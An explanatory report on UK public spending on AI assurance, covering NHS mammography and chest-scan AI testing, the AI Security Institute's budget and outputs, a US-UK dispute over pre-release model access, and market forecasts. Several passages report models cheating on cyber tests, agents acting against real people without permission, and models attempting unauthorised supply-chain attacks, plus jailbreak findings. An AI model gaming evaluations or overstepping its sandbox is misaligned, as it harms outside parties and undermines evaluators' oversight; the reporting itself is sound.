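# Public Investment in AI Assurance: Returns, Costs and Other Ways to Pay for AI Safety Infrastructure

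## What are AI assurance and shared safety infrastructure?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy. The word comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), and people in cyber security and quality management also use it. Assurance work ranges from a workshop about risks to a clinical study of a hundred thousand patients. Developers do it on their own products, specialist firms sell it, and the UK government has tried to build an assurance industry since 2021.

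Assurers also need things that a single client would rarely commission, such as agreed ways of measuring, test data, laboratories, and records of what has gone wrong elsewhere. These make up shared safety infrastructure, which means the tools, methods, data, standards and institutions for AI safety that many parties can use. Governments have begun to pay for some of it. Whether they should pay for more depends on what the money buys, who else might pay, and what counts as a return.

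### A hospital buys a diagnostic tool

Suppose a UK breast-screening hospital wants software to read its mammograms. Two people currently read each mammogram, and a panel settles disagreements; the software would replace the second reader. UK law treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device, so the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates it. The hospital still has to find out whether the tool works on its own scanners and patients. Two studies of the National Health Service (NHS), one of breast screening and one of chest scans, together cover most of the steps involved.

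Someone must first decide what to measure. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Google, NHS hospitals and universities, tested Google's software in the role of second reader. The researchers measured its sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom it flagged, and its specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. Both measures depend on which cancers are counted. When the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months of the screen, the software's sensitivity was 54%, against 44% for the first human reader. When they counted only the cancers found by screening, the software's sensitivity was 91%. Both figures are valid, but if one supplier reported 91% and another 54% because they had counted cancers differently, a buyer could not tell from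 those figures which tool finds more cancers.

The trial's managers agreed in advance that the software would pass if it fell no more than five percentage points below the first reader on either measure. That margin is strict compared with earlier research on breast screening, but it could still affect many women. About 98% of those in the study had no cancer, so software that fell the full five points on specificity would flag nearly five more healthy women in every hundred screened. The first reader recalled only 5.5 per hundred in total. The software's specificity was about one point below the first reader's.

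That result came from past images of 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2016, whose later health the team already knew. The team then tested the software on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites over the winter of 2023–24, without letting its output affect anyone's care. At the two screening services that ran the sites, the software flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. It could still rank suspicious images above normal ones as well as before, but scanners, patients and readers had all changed since 2016, and the cut-off score for a recall was now too low. The team raised it, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second rate was still well above the team's limit of two percentage points above the first reader's rate.

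This is a general weakness of testing before sale. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) also concludes that controlled tests alone do not reproduce real-world performance well enough. The report covers a publicly funded scheme in which the regulator works through hard cases with makers of medical AI.

Results then have to reach the people who decide, and the NHS has struggled with this. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed a programme in which 66 hospital trusts, grouped in 12 networks, bought AI for chest scans. Networks received between four and nine tenders each. Panel members described piles of documents, some too technical to use, and some members doubted that they could tell the tenders apart. After a network had chosen, its trusts still ran their own safety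 and data checks, often on their own forms. The programme had expected contracts by November 2023, but the three networks studied most closely signed theirs between March and September 2024. The evidence comes largely from 51 interviews, so it shows that buyers had these problems but not how common they were.

Once the tool is in use, the hospital must keep monitoring it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) compares this to the MOT, the UK's periodic roadworthiness test for cars. The manufacturer must by law monitor its product after sale, and the hospital is responsible for local checks. The hospital should keep a list of its tools and their versions, put a named person in charge, compare the AI's output with pathology results or patient outcomes, and track how often the AI and the radiologists disagree.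 For example, if the rate of disagreement over collapsed lungs rose from 3% to 8% between two audits, someone should review those cases.

The College also describes a site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system's software changed the contrast and processing of the images. This tripled an AI tool's recall rate, so that it flagged nearly half of all studies. A new threshold corrected the problem, but only because staff had noticed the increase.

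Regulation is moving towards this kind of continuing check. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, including stronger assurance after sale. The response does not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

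### Developer, buyer and third party

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists three kinds of assurer: a system's developer, its deployer, and a third party. For the mammography software, these would be Google, the hospital, and an organisation independent of both.

The developer of an AI system knows the most about it, which may be why developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers in the UK. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counts 524 firms that sell assurance, including 225 developers and 84 specialists. But a developer also has a stake in the result, and it may tolerate risks that the people affected by the system would not. The department held focus groups with 35 members of the public, who felt that they could not trust assurance from a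 profit-making developer alone. This is a small sample, but the same concern has a long history in auditing.

Buyers know their own setting, which mattered a great deal in London, but many, such as district hospitals, lack expertise in assurance. Some public bodies do have it. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes an intelligence organisation that does nearly all its assurance in-house, in a sector that took up AI before there was much of an assurance market to buy from.

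Third-party assurance is assurance by a body independent of both the system's developer and its user. When UK police forces wanted to know how accurate and how biased live facial recognition was, they went to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, which brought in a private company for part of the work. An independent assessor needs access to the system, and the developer controls that access. The assessor's own work also has to be checked. In 2024 the department found no working arrangements for judging the quality of assurance tools and services, and no fully active certification scheme. The national accreditation body, UKAS, has since set up a technical committee to define good practice for those who certify how organisations manage AI.

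### What one client buys and what many can share

Most of what assurance firms sell is either advice and training or technical tools for assessing systems. A typical service is an audit of one hospital's software. The hospital pays for the audit, the auditor can't spend that time on other clients, and the hospital may keep the report to itself.

Infrastructure serves people who did not commission it. A single piece of assurance work can also serve as infrastructure. The police commissioned a facial-recognition study from the NPL, but the report is public, so other forces and campaigners can use it too. The trade association techUK argues in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that reusable evidence would cut cost and duplication for buyers and suppliers. The 66 trusts with their separate forms are a fair example of what happens without it.

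Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can exclude people who do not pay. An auditor's time is a private good, since it is used up and easy to charge for. A public good, such as a published method for measuring bias, can be used by one party without leaving less for others, and non-payers are hard to exclude. Club goods, such as subscription databases, fall in between because many people can share them but the owner can exclude non-payers.

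A spillover is a benefit of an investment that goes to people other than the investor. If one hospital pays for a silent trial and discovers that a certain scanner interferes with a certain AI tool, every other hospital that uses the two together benefits from the finding. Karner and colleagues expect wider spillovers from a larger assurance industry, including a larger pool of skills and more confident use of AI, but they do not measure them. An investor who cannot profit from such benefits has reason to spend too little.

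The table places the main kinds of shared infrastructure in these classes.

| Infrastructure | Example | Class | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open test and assurance software | Bailo, a free tool from the intelligence agency GCHQ for storing models and their records | Public good | Government, philanthropy, or a body that needs the tool anyway |
| Measurement science | The NPL's Centre for AI Measurement | Public good once published | Government |
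| Reference data | OPTIMAM, a database of mammograms | Club good | Government to build it, users to help run it |
| Standards | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | Club good where copies are for sale, with large spillovers | Industry, with some public support |
| Incident records | Yellow Card, the MHRA's reporting scheme | Public good if open, club good if for members only | Government or an industry levy (a compulsory charge) |
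| Secure test facilities | Ministry of Defence test sites | Club good until full | Users, perhaps with public start-up money |
| Public evaluators | The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests the most capable general-purpose models | Private good in staff time, public good in published findings | Government, or fees for testing one product |

Several of these placements are less settled than the table suggests. Reference data costs almost nothing to copy, which suggests it is a public good, but medical images carry duties of confidentiality, and a test set loses value once a developer has trained on it. Kelly and colleagues had to replace any woman whose images had already been used to train or test the software. So whoever funds a good test set, its keeper has to restrict access to part of it to keep the test valid.

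There is still a strong case for pooling the data. The study included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity, too few to tell whether the software worked as well for them as for other women. The team estimated that a proper check needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The smaller of the two London services contributed 3,220 cases across all groups in about two months.

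Test facilities, by contrast, have limited capacity. The MHRA's scheme received 51 applications for its second phase and accepted seven. Places are therefore scarce, and the regulator could in principle charge for them, while the lessons it publishes are free to every manufacturer.

Incident records become more useful as more people report, but each person who reports gets little of the benefit. Many clinicians do not know that Yellow Card covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, a summary of evidence to the national commission. Limiting the records to subscribers might bring in money, but it would also keep warnings from hospitals that could have used them.

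The class of a good is only a clue to who might pay for it. GCHQ could have kept Bailo to itself but released it to everyone, and a club good with large spillovers may still deserve public money.

### Three meanings of "return"

The return on public spending can mean different things. In the narrowest sense, it is revenue to the state, such as tax from assurance firms and their staff or fees for the use of a public laboratory. A finance ministry might have this sense in mind when it asks whether a programme pays for itself.

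Government documents on assurance mostly use a second meaning, the gain to the national economy. The usual measure is gross value added (GVA), the value of what a sector produces minus the cost of the goods and services it buys in. In its 2024 study, the department estimated the UK assurance market's GVA at about £1.01 billion. Assurance can also produce gains outside the sector by letting others adopt AI sooner or with fewer failures. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second reader with software cut total reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by about 18%. If a hospital would not have used the software without good tests, some of that gain is due to the tests, though it is hard to say how much.

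The third meaning is harm avoided. At its first setting in London, the software flagged at least seven more women in every hundred than the first reader did. In live use, a panel would have had to review these extra cases, and any healthy woman it called back would have worried needlessly. The silent trial caught the fault before it could affect anyone. Little of this benefit would appear in tax receipts or in the assurance industry's output.

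The three can't simply be added together. Tax revenue is part of the economic gain, so a sum that includes both counts the same money twice. A sector's GVA can also fall when its customers become better off. If 66 trusts each paid a firm to run the same check, the assurance industry's output would include 66 fees. If the trusts shared one report instead, the industry would shrink but the health service would be better off.

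## How much has the UK committed, and what has it bought?

Since 2023 the UK government has committed roughly £600 million to AI assurance and the safety research behind it, nearly 90% of it to the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government's multi-billion-pound AI programmes fund computing power, chips and investment in AI companies rather than assurance.

Nearly all of these figures are announcements or planned budgets, and actual spending may differ. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) warned in its *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* that it may move money between years and may cut programmes that underspend or disappoint.

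### Money for testing and safety research

In April 2023, the UK government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

Ministers gave AISI £240 million in the June 2025 spending review, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025). DSIT later divided this into £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030, which it intended to keep current operations going. The annual budget is 9% lower than the £66 million AISI had for 2025–26, and it will not rise with inflation.

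In October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say over what period it would provide the money. If AISI received it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

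Funding for the wider assurance market is much smaller. In September 2025 the government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The fund supports research, pilots, prototypes and new assurance methods, especially for highly capable systems, according to the OECD's policy database entry *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). Four months later the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. The centre forms part of the £11 million fund, according to IT Pro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*.

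If so, only about £0.5 million of the £11 million remains for everyone else, including inventors seeking grants. That would be less than £1,000 for each of the 524 assurance firms that the department counted in 2024. Firms may still benefit from the centre, which plans to help them develop and pilot their tools. There is also a good case for spending the money this way, since published measurement science is a public good.

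The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky research, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to find mathematical ways to guarantee how an AI system will behave. The money comes from ARIA's general budget, which DSIT plans to raise from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30.

| Announced | Recipient | Amount | Period | Is the money new? |
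|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The taskforce that became AISI | £100m | Initial funding | Yes |
| 2024 | ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | £59m | Several years | No, part of ARIA's budget |
| Budget for 2025–26 | AISI | £66m | One year | No, running costs |
| June 2025 | AISI | £240m | April 2026 to March 2030 | No, continues existing work |
| September 2025 | AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11m | Not stated | Yes, a new fund |
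| January 2026 | Centre for AI Measurement, NPL | £10.5m | Not stated | No, part of the £11m |
| October 2026 | AISI | £120m | Not stated | Yes, on top of the £240m |

The amounts in the table add up to £596 million, counting the measurement centre once. Some of this pays for research that an assurance buyer such as a hospital may never use. For example, AISI concentrates on frontier models and on dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and does not check whether a mammography tool works in a London clinic.

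The sums are also small compared with what AI companies spend. Anthropic, an American developer whose models AISI tests, had operating expenses of more than $12 billion (about £9 billion) in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. AISI's planned £60 million a year is less than 1% of that.

### Two totals for the autumn package

The extra £120 million for AISI was part of a larger set of AI announcements around the autumn 2026 Budget. Some accounts put the whole package at about £600 million and others at more than £700 million. Both counts are reasonable, but they were made at different times.

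The Treasury announced most of the package on 24 October, the week before the Budget, listing items that add up to £621 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), compiled after the Budget, lists items that add up to just over £700 million. Almost all of the difference comes from two items. techUK included a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund for work across government, which was not on the Treasury's list, and it put a scheme for buying research and development from British companies at £80 million rather than the Treasury's £60 million.

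The higher total excludes another Budget commitment, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). The unit will investigate incidents in which AI agents, systems that take their own actions to carry out tasks, go out of control. The same article mentions £154 million for cyber defences, but this may include the two cyber projects that techUK had already counted, so adding it could count the same money twice.

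AISI receives about a sixth of the package, while biosecurity and cyber defence receive more than twice as much. The biosecurity money will help pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, with additional credits for using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The laboratory may well be worth having, but it is not an investment in assurance, which would establish whether the AI itself deserves trust.

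The next table lists the main commitments that people might mistake for assurance spending.

| Announced | Purpose | Recipient | Amount | Period | Is the money new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Compute | AI Research Resource, for researchers and start-ups | About £1bn | Four years | Yes, in the spending review |
| June 2025 | Compute | Supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh | £750m | Not stated | Revives a paused project |
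| June 2025 | Investment in AI firms | Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500m | Four years | Yes, in the spending review |
| By June 2026 | Chips | AI hardware plan | £1.1bn | Not stated | May overlap with compute |
| October 2026 | Chips | Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18–20m | Not stated | Yes |
| October 2026 | Biosecurity | National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Not stated | Yes |
| October 2026 | Cyber defence | National Cyber Shield | £60m | First phase | Yes |
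| October 2026 | Cyber defence | National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Not stated | Yes |
| Autumn 2026 Budget | Incidents involving AI agents | National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Not stated | Yes |

The agentic security unit comes closest to shared safety infrastructure. If it publishes what it learns from each incident, rather than keeping it within government, developers and buyers could use the findings as hospitals use reports of faulty devices.

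### Where the billions go

In the foreword to its 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the global AI assurance industry "multi-billion-pound". The department also forecast that the UK's own industry could add £18.8 billion a year to the economy by 2035. Both figures describe the industry, not public spending.

The government does have AI programmes of that size. Osborne Clarke put the AI settlement in the 2025 spending review at about £2 billion over four years. AISI's £240 million was about an eighth of that, and most of the rest was for compute and the Sovereign AI Unit. The items the firm listed add up to nearly £2.5 billion, so some probably overlap or come from other budgets. A year later, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in "sovereign AI capabilities" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This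 was the hardware plan plus the Sovereign AI Unit's fund.

A little of this money could reach assurance firms. The minister named "AI trust, integrity and assurance" as one of five priority areas for sovereign AI, but the investments she mentioned were in companies that make models or hardware. The scheme for buying research and development now also covers assurance, along with healthcare and other fields. According to techUK, the assurance roadmap still has no dedicated funding line.

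### What AISI has produced

An output is something an organisation makes or does, such as a test report. An outcome is a change that follows from it, such as a model that is harder to misuse. AISI's outputs are fairly easy to list.

Part of what the UK's money has bought is AISI's workforce. AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by the end of the 2025–26 financial year, according to DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). It attracted them despite paying less than private companies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Few governments have this much in-house expertise in frontier models, and one that waited for an emergency before hiring would probably struggle to find it.

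These staff test models. In some tests, they give a model a simulated computer network to attack and measure how far it gets through a long sequence of steps. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of these simulated attacks.

AISI has tested more than 30 models since November 2023. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave this figure to Parliament in October 2025, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AISI's director repeated it that December, and DSIT used it again in accounts it published in July 2026. Because the figure is cumulative, it does not show how much AISI tested in 2025–26 or whether the pace is rising.

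The staff also look for ways around the safeguards that developers build into their models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by AISI's director at the time, reports that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. It also reports that a separate exercise with the security company Grey Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. The size of the gap suggests that the two exercises counted very different things, so these totals are a poor measure of performance. AISI tests models before and after release, so some of these flaws may have been found only after the public had access.

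AISI's clearest contribution to shared infrastructure is Inspect, software for testing AI models that it released free of charge in April 2024. Testers write a set of tasks and use Inspect to run a model on them, give it tools and score the results, sometimes with the help of another model. AISI has added a toolkit for running tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should stop an agent from affecting anything outside.

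Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own software. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo said that Inspect had features that would have taken months to build, and Apollo now uses it for all its new tests. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Other governments also use it, including the US government, and AISI has helped its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These examples don't show how many organisations use Inspect, so the total saving is unknown. Still, each new user costs AISI very little, and evaluators can check each other's results more easily if they use the same software.

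AISI also studies how to test well. In 2026 it found that models cheated in all of its tests of cyber capability. It also found that the same model can solve harder tasks when testers let it use more computing power than standard tests allow. As with the breast-screening software, the score depends on a choice the testers make, so a buyer or government comparing two models needs to know whether the testers used the same limit for both.

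AISI also studies how AI affects people and society. One study of how AI systems persuade people, with more than 76,000 participants, appeared in *Science*. AISI also gives grants to outside researchers, partly through the Alignment Project, a fund it shares with other donors.

Testing has also caused harm. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission from the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI disclosed the incident and later investigated why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software or services that the target relies on. By October AISI had tightened the security of its tests, though it said some work remained. Publishing the details helps other evaluators avoid the same mistake, but a full account of what public money bought should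 include the incident.

### What has changed as a result

Outcomes are harder to establish. One promising sign is that developers' safeguards have become harder to defeat. Over several generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, Computer Weekly reported, though every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way. AISI may deserve part of the credit, because it reports flaws to developers and works with them on fixes. But developers also employ their own testers and have their own reasons to prevent misuse, and nobody has separated AISI's effect from theirs.

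Developers also might not delay a launch to fix a flaw that AISI finds. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and that some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch, but did not respond to the claim about its findings.

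The government has used AISI's findings to warn businesses about AI cyber threats. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI found the model substantially better at cyber offence than any it had previously assessed. The government cited this in an open letter to business leaders, adding that AISI estimated frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Such a warning is valuable if companies improve their defences in response, or if ministers would otherwise have relied on the developer's word. It is not known how many companies acted on the letter.

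Official performance measures do not help much in judging AISI's results. DSIT placed AISI's work under its "technology you can trust" objective, for which the only indicator was the share of adults who had recently seen or experienced something potentially harmful online. The share was 66% in summer 2025, down from 68% a year earlier. AISI could prevent a serious biological attack without changing this number, and the number could improve for reasons unrelated to AISI.

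Outside scrutiny has been thin too. The head of the National Audit Office gave DSIT's 2024–25 accounts a clean opinion, which means that they present the department's finances fairly, but not that AISI was good value for money. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to reply and had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

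In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded DSIT and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. This makes the money harder to follow, because comparing AISI's planned budget with its spending now means tracing it from one department's accounts to another's.

AISI's value also depends on what would have happened without it. Economists call the part of an outcome that would not have happened without public money "additionality". Suppose AISI finds a dangerous jailbreak in March and the developer fixes it in April. If the developer's own testers would have found and fixed the same flaw in May, AISI's contribution was to get it fixed a month earlier. If nobody else would have found it until a criminal did, the contribution was much larger.

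How much AISI has added probably differs across its work. Apollo already had testing software, so without Inspect it would have kept using its own and spent more on developing it. A new evaluator with little money might be unable to run serious tests without Inspect. Some of AISI's researchers came from Google DeepMind and universities, and some would have done safety research there if they had stayed. Their move still helps ministers, who can now ask their own experts about a new model, but AISI has added less to the world's total safety research than you would expect from its headcount.

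AISI's tests also have more substitutes than in 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who regard the institute as highly effective, note growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. If several skilled teams test the same model, another is likely to find fewer new flaws, though it can also catch the others' mistakes. AISI can still give the UK government findings it can see and use immediately, which an American team may not.

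### Access by permission

AISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model before release. It tests in voluntary collaboration with developers, as Narayan told Parliament in 2025. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had provided their latest models, he replied that the government does not give a running commentary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how complete AISI's access has been.

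For more than two years the arrangement seemed to work well, giving developers free expert testing and the government early knowledge of upcoming models. But most of the leading developers are American, and in 2026 the US government began taking more control over who could see new models. In June it introduced a voluntary scheme under which it would preview certain models before any other trusted partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Later that month the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models.

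In early September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first, though similar American organisations got it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no public explanation. At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

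On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The White House wanted to be sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

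On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the US government had reversed its position. American developers could again give AISI early access without defying Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two news reports. The request may have been made before the first report, and the reversal may have come before the second. Developers can still decline to cooperate, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

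The episode was too short to show what happens when AISI loses access for a long time, but it does show which parts of its work depend on early access. AISI continued to publish during the interruption. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it had already tested, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Inspect and research on testing methods don't depend on early access, and neither do tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

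Tests after release can still provide useful warning. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models had roughly the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A closed model therefore indicates what anyone may soon be able to download, and AISI can study it on launch day even without early access. But without early access, AISI loses the chance to find flaws that the developer could fix before anyone uses the model. The delay may be only days or weeks, but that could be important if the model could help someone build a weapon.

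The extra £120 million will pay for more testing, but only legislation could give AISI a right of access to the models. In the Lords debate in June, one peer asked for AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in the UK. The minister preferred to leave AI risks to sector regulators, who in her view know their fields best. That may suit the mammography tool, which already has a medical regulator. It is less convincing for a frontier model that can write software, advise patients and help with a cyber attack, because no single sector's regulator is responsible for all of those uses.

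A British law would also have limits. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, giving developers that want British customers a strong reason to comply. But if the US government again asked American companies to keep their models from British testers, those companies would have to choose between the two governments. Some might launch in the UK late or not at all, which would hurt British users and businesses.

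## Where do the multi-billion-pound forecasts come from?

Most of the large figures for AI assurance come from two studies from 2024. In one, a consultancy working for the UK government estimated what British assurance firms add to the economy. In the other, an American investment firm that backs assurance companies forecast the size of the world market. Writers who later used these figures sometimes changed the date, confused value added with revenue, or credited AISI with an industry that largely existed before it.

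### The UK figures

The department hired Frontier Economics to measure the UK market, find out what was holding it back and suggest policies, according to the consultancy's *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*. Frontier Economics produced the estimate of £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA) that the department reported in 2024.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology divides the 524 firms behind that figure into 84 specialists, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, for which assurance is one business among several, and 33 companies that do assurance in-house. It left out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not sell commercial services. The specialists contributed about £360 million of the £1.01 billion. Much of the rest comes from companies that both build and assess AI, so the figure is a poor measure of how much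 independent checking goes on.

Nobody knows how much more assurance customers would buy. The department estimated that possible demand exceeds the market's current turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. It had an interest in the result because it was already trying to build the industry. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the same study openly reported that demand was weak.

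The first forecast, £6.53 billion of GVA by 2035, is an extrapolation. Frontier took the market's growth over the previous five years and assumed that it would continue at a similar rate. Going from £1.01 billion to £6.53 billion in 11 years requires growth of about 18% a year:

(6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 0.18

Frontier and the department both say the market could reach this size even if many of its current barriers remained, so the £6.53 billion is close to a forecast of what happens without much new policy. It is the output of a single year, 2035, and about £1 billion of it already existed. The title of the government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, makes the figure sound like a ten-year total and a result of government action. If the market did grow by 18% a year, its total output from 2025 to 2035 would be about £35 billion.

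The higher forecast appeared in September 2025, in the minister Feryal Clark's foreword to the roadmap from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. She wrote that the market could reach "over £18.8 billion" by 2035 if the UK addressed barriers to widespread AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year. Clark's accompanying statement to Parliament, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, gives the figure as "as much as £18.8 billion", making it a maximum rather than a minimum. The foreword does not show how the figure was calculated, and Frontier's summary of its own research does not mention it.

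The £18.8 billion forecast depends on a condition about the use of AI in general. The department calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning that companies buy more of it as they use more AI. Good assurance may persuade some companies to adopt AI sooner, but so might cheaper software or better-trained staff. The £12.3 billion difference between the two forecasts would depend on all of these.

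The £18.8 billion forecast is nearly five times what the department says the UK's mature cyber security assurance industry is worth, and 60% more than the gross value added (GVA) of the whole UK AI sector in 2024, which was £11.8 billion according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. But that sector's GVA had doubled in a year, after rising by more than half the year before. Annual growth of 30% looks modest by comparison, though it would be much harder to sustain for 11 years than to achieve once.

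People still use the 2024 estimate. Karner and colleagues repeated it in January 2026, as did Cavanaugh and Camilleri that November. A new count would be useful, but it might not settle which forecast is closer. The market in 2026 would be about £1.4 billion on the lower forecast and about £1.7 billion on the higher one. A count could easily be wrong by that £0.3 billion difference, because it is hard to decide which firms to include.

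### The $276 billion forecast

The global figure comes from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm in San Francisco. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) reports Juniper's forecast that the market for AI assurance technology would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. To reach that total, the market would have to more than double each year on average, growing by about 109% a year.

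Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways took their definition of assurance technology from Juniper's report, and it is very broad. It covers five areas:

- techniques for making AI systems pursue their developers' goals
- security for AI systems and the hardware they run on
- tools for auditing
- tools for managing risk
- ways to identify AI-generated content and AI agents

Their examples include tamper-proof cases for computer chips, content moderation, and AI that defends businesses against cyber attacks. Some of the technologies did not yet exist. A mammography audit would count, but so would much of what a hospital considers ordinary IT security. Juniper may define the field even more broadly. *Juniper Ventures*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, includes energy and physical networking in "assurance infrastructure".

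Juniper also has a direct financial interest in the market. It invests only in AI assurance, and it launched its first fund in 2024, the year its forecast began to circulate. DNV, a Norwegian company that works in assurance, has since committed $2.5 million to the second fund. A forecast of rapid growth helps a firm like this attract investors and founders, and readers should know that even if Juniper fully believes its forecast.

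More recent forecasts are far lower, although they cover less. Gartner (2026), a research company, expects the market for securing AI to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7% on 2026, and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. That implies about $2.8 billion in 2026, whereas a steady path to Juniper's $276 billion would have passed $14 billion by 2026. Dell'Oro, another research company, expects AI systems security to grow from almost nothing to nearly $8 billion by 2030, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts $15.8 billion in 2030 for off-the-shelf software that helps companies govern their AI.

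| Forecast | Source | What it covers | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.01bn in 2024 to £6.53bn in 2035 | Frontier Economics, for the government | GVA of UK assurance firms, with recent growth continuing | 18% |
| £1.01bn in 2024 to £18.8bn in 2035 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | GVA of UK assurance firms, if barriers to AI adoption fall | 30% |
| $1.6bn in 2023 to $276bn in 2030 | Juniper Ventures, as reported by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways | World market for five broad areas of technology | 109% |
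| $2.8bn in 2026 to $7.7bn in 2028 | Gartner | World market for securing AI | 65% |
| Almost nothing to nearly $8bn in 2030 | Dell'Oro, as reported by ISE Magazine | World market for AI systems security | Not meaningful |
| $15.8bn in 2030 | Forrester | World spending on off-the-shelf AI governance software | 30% |

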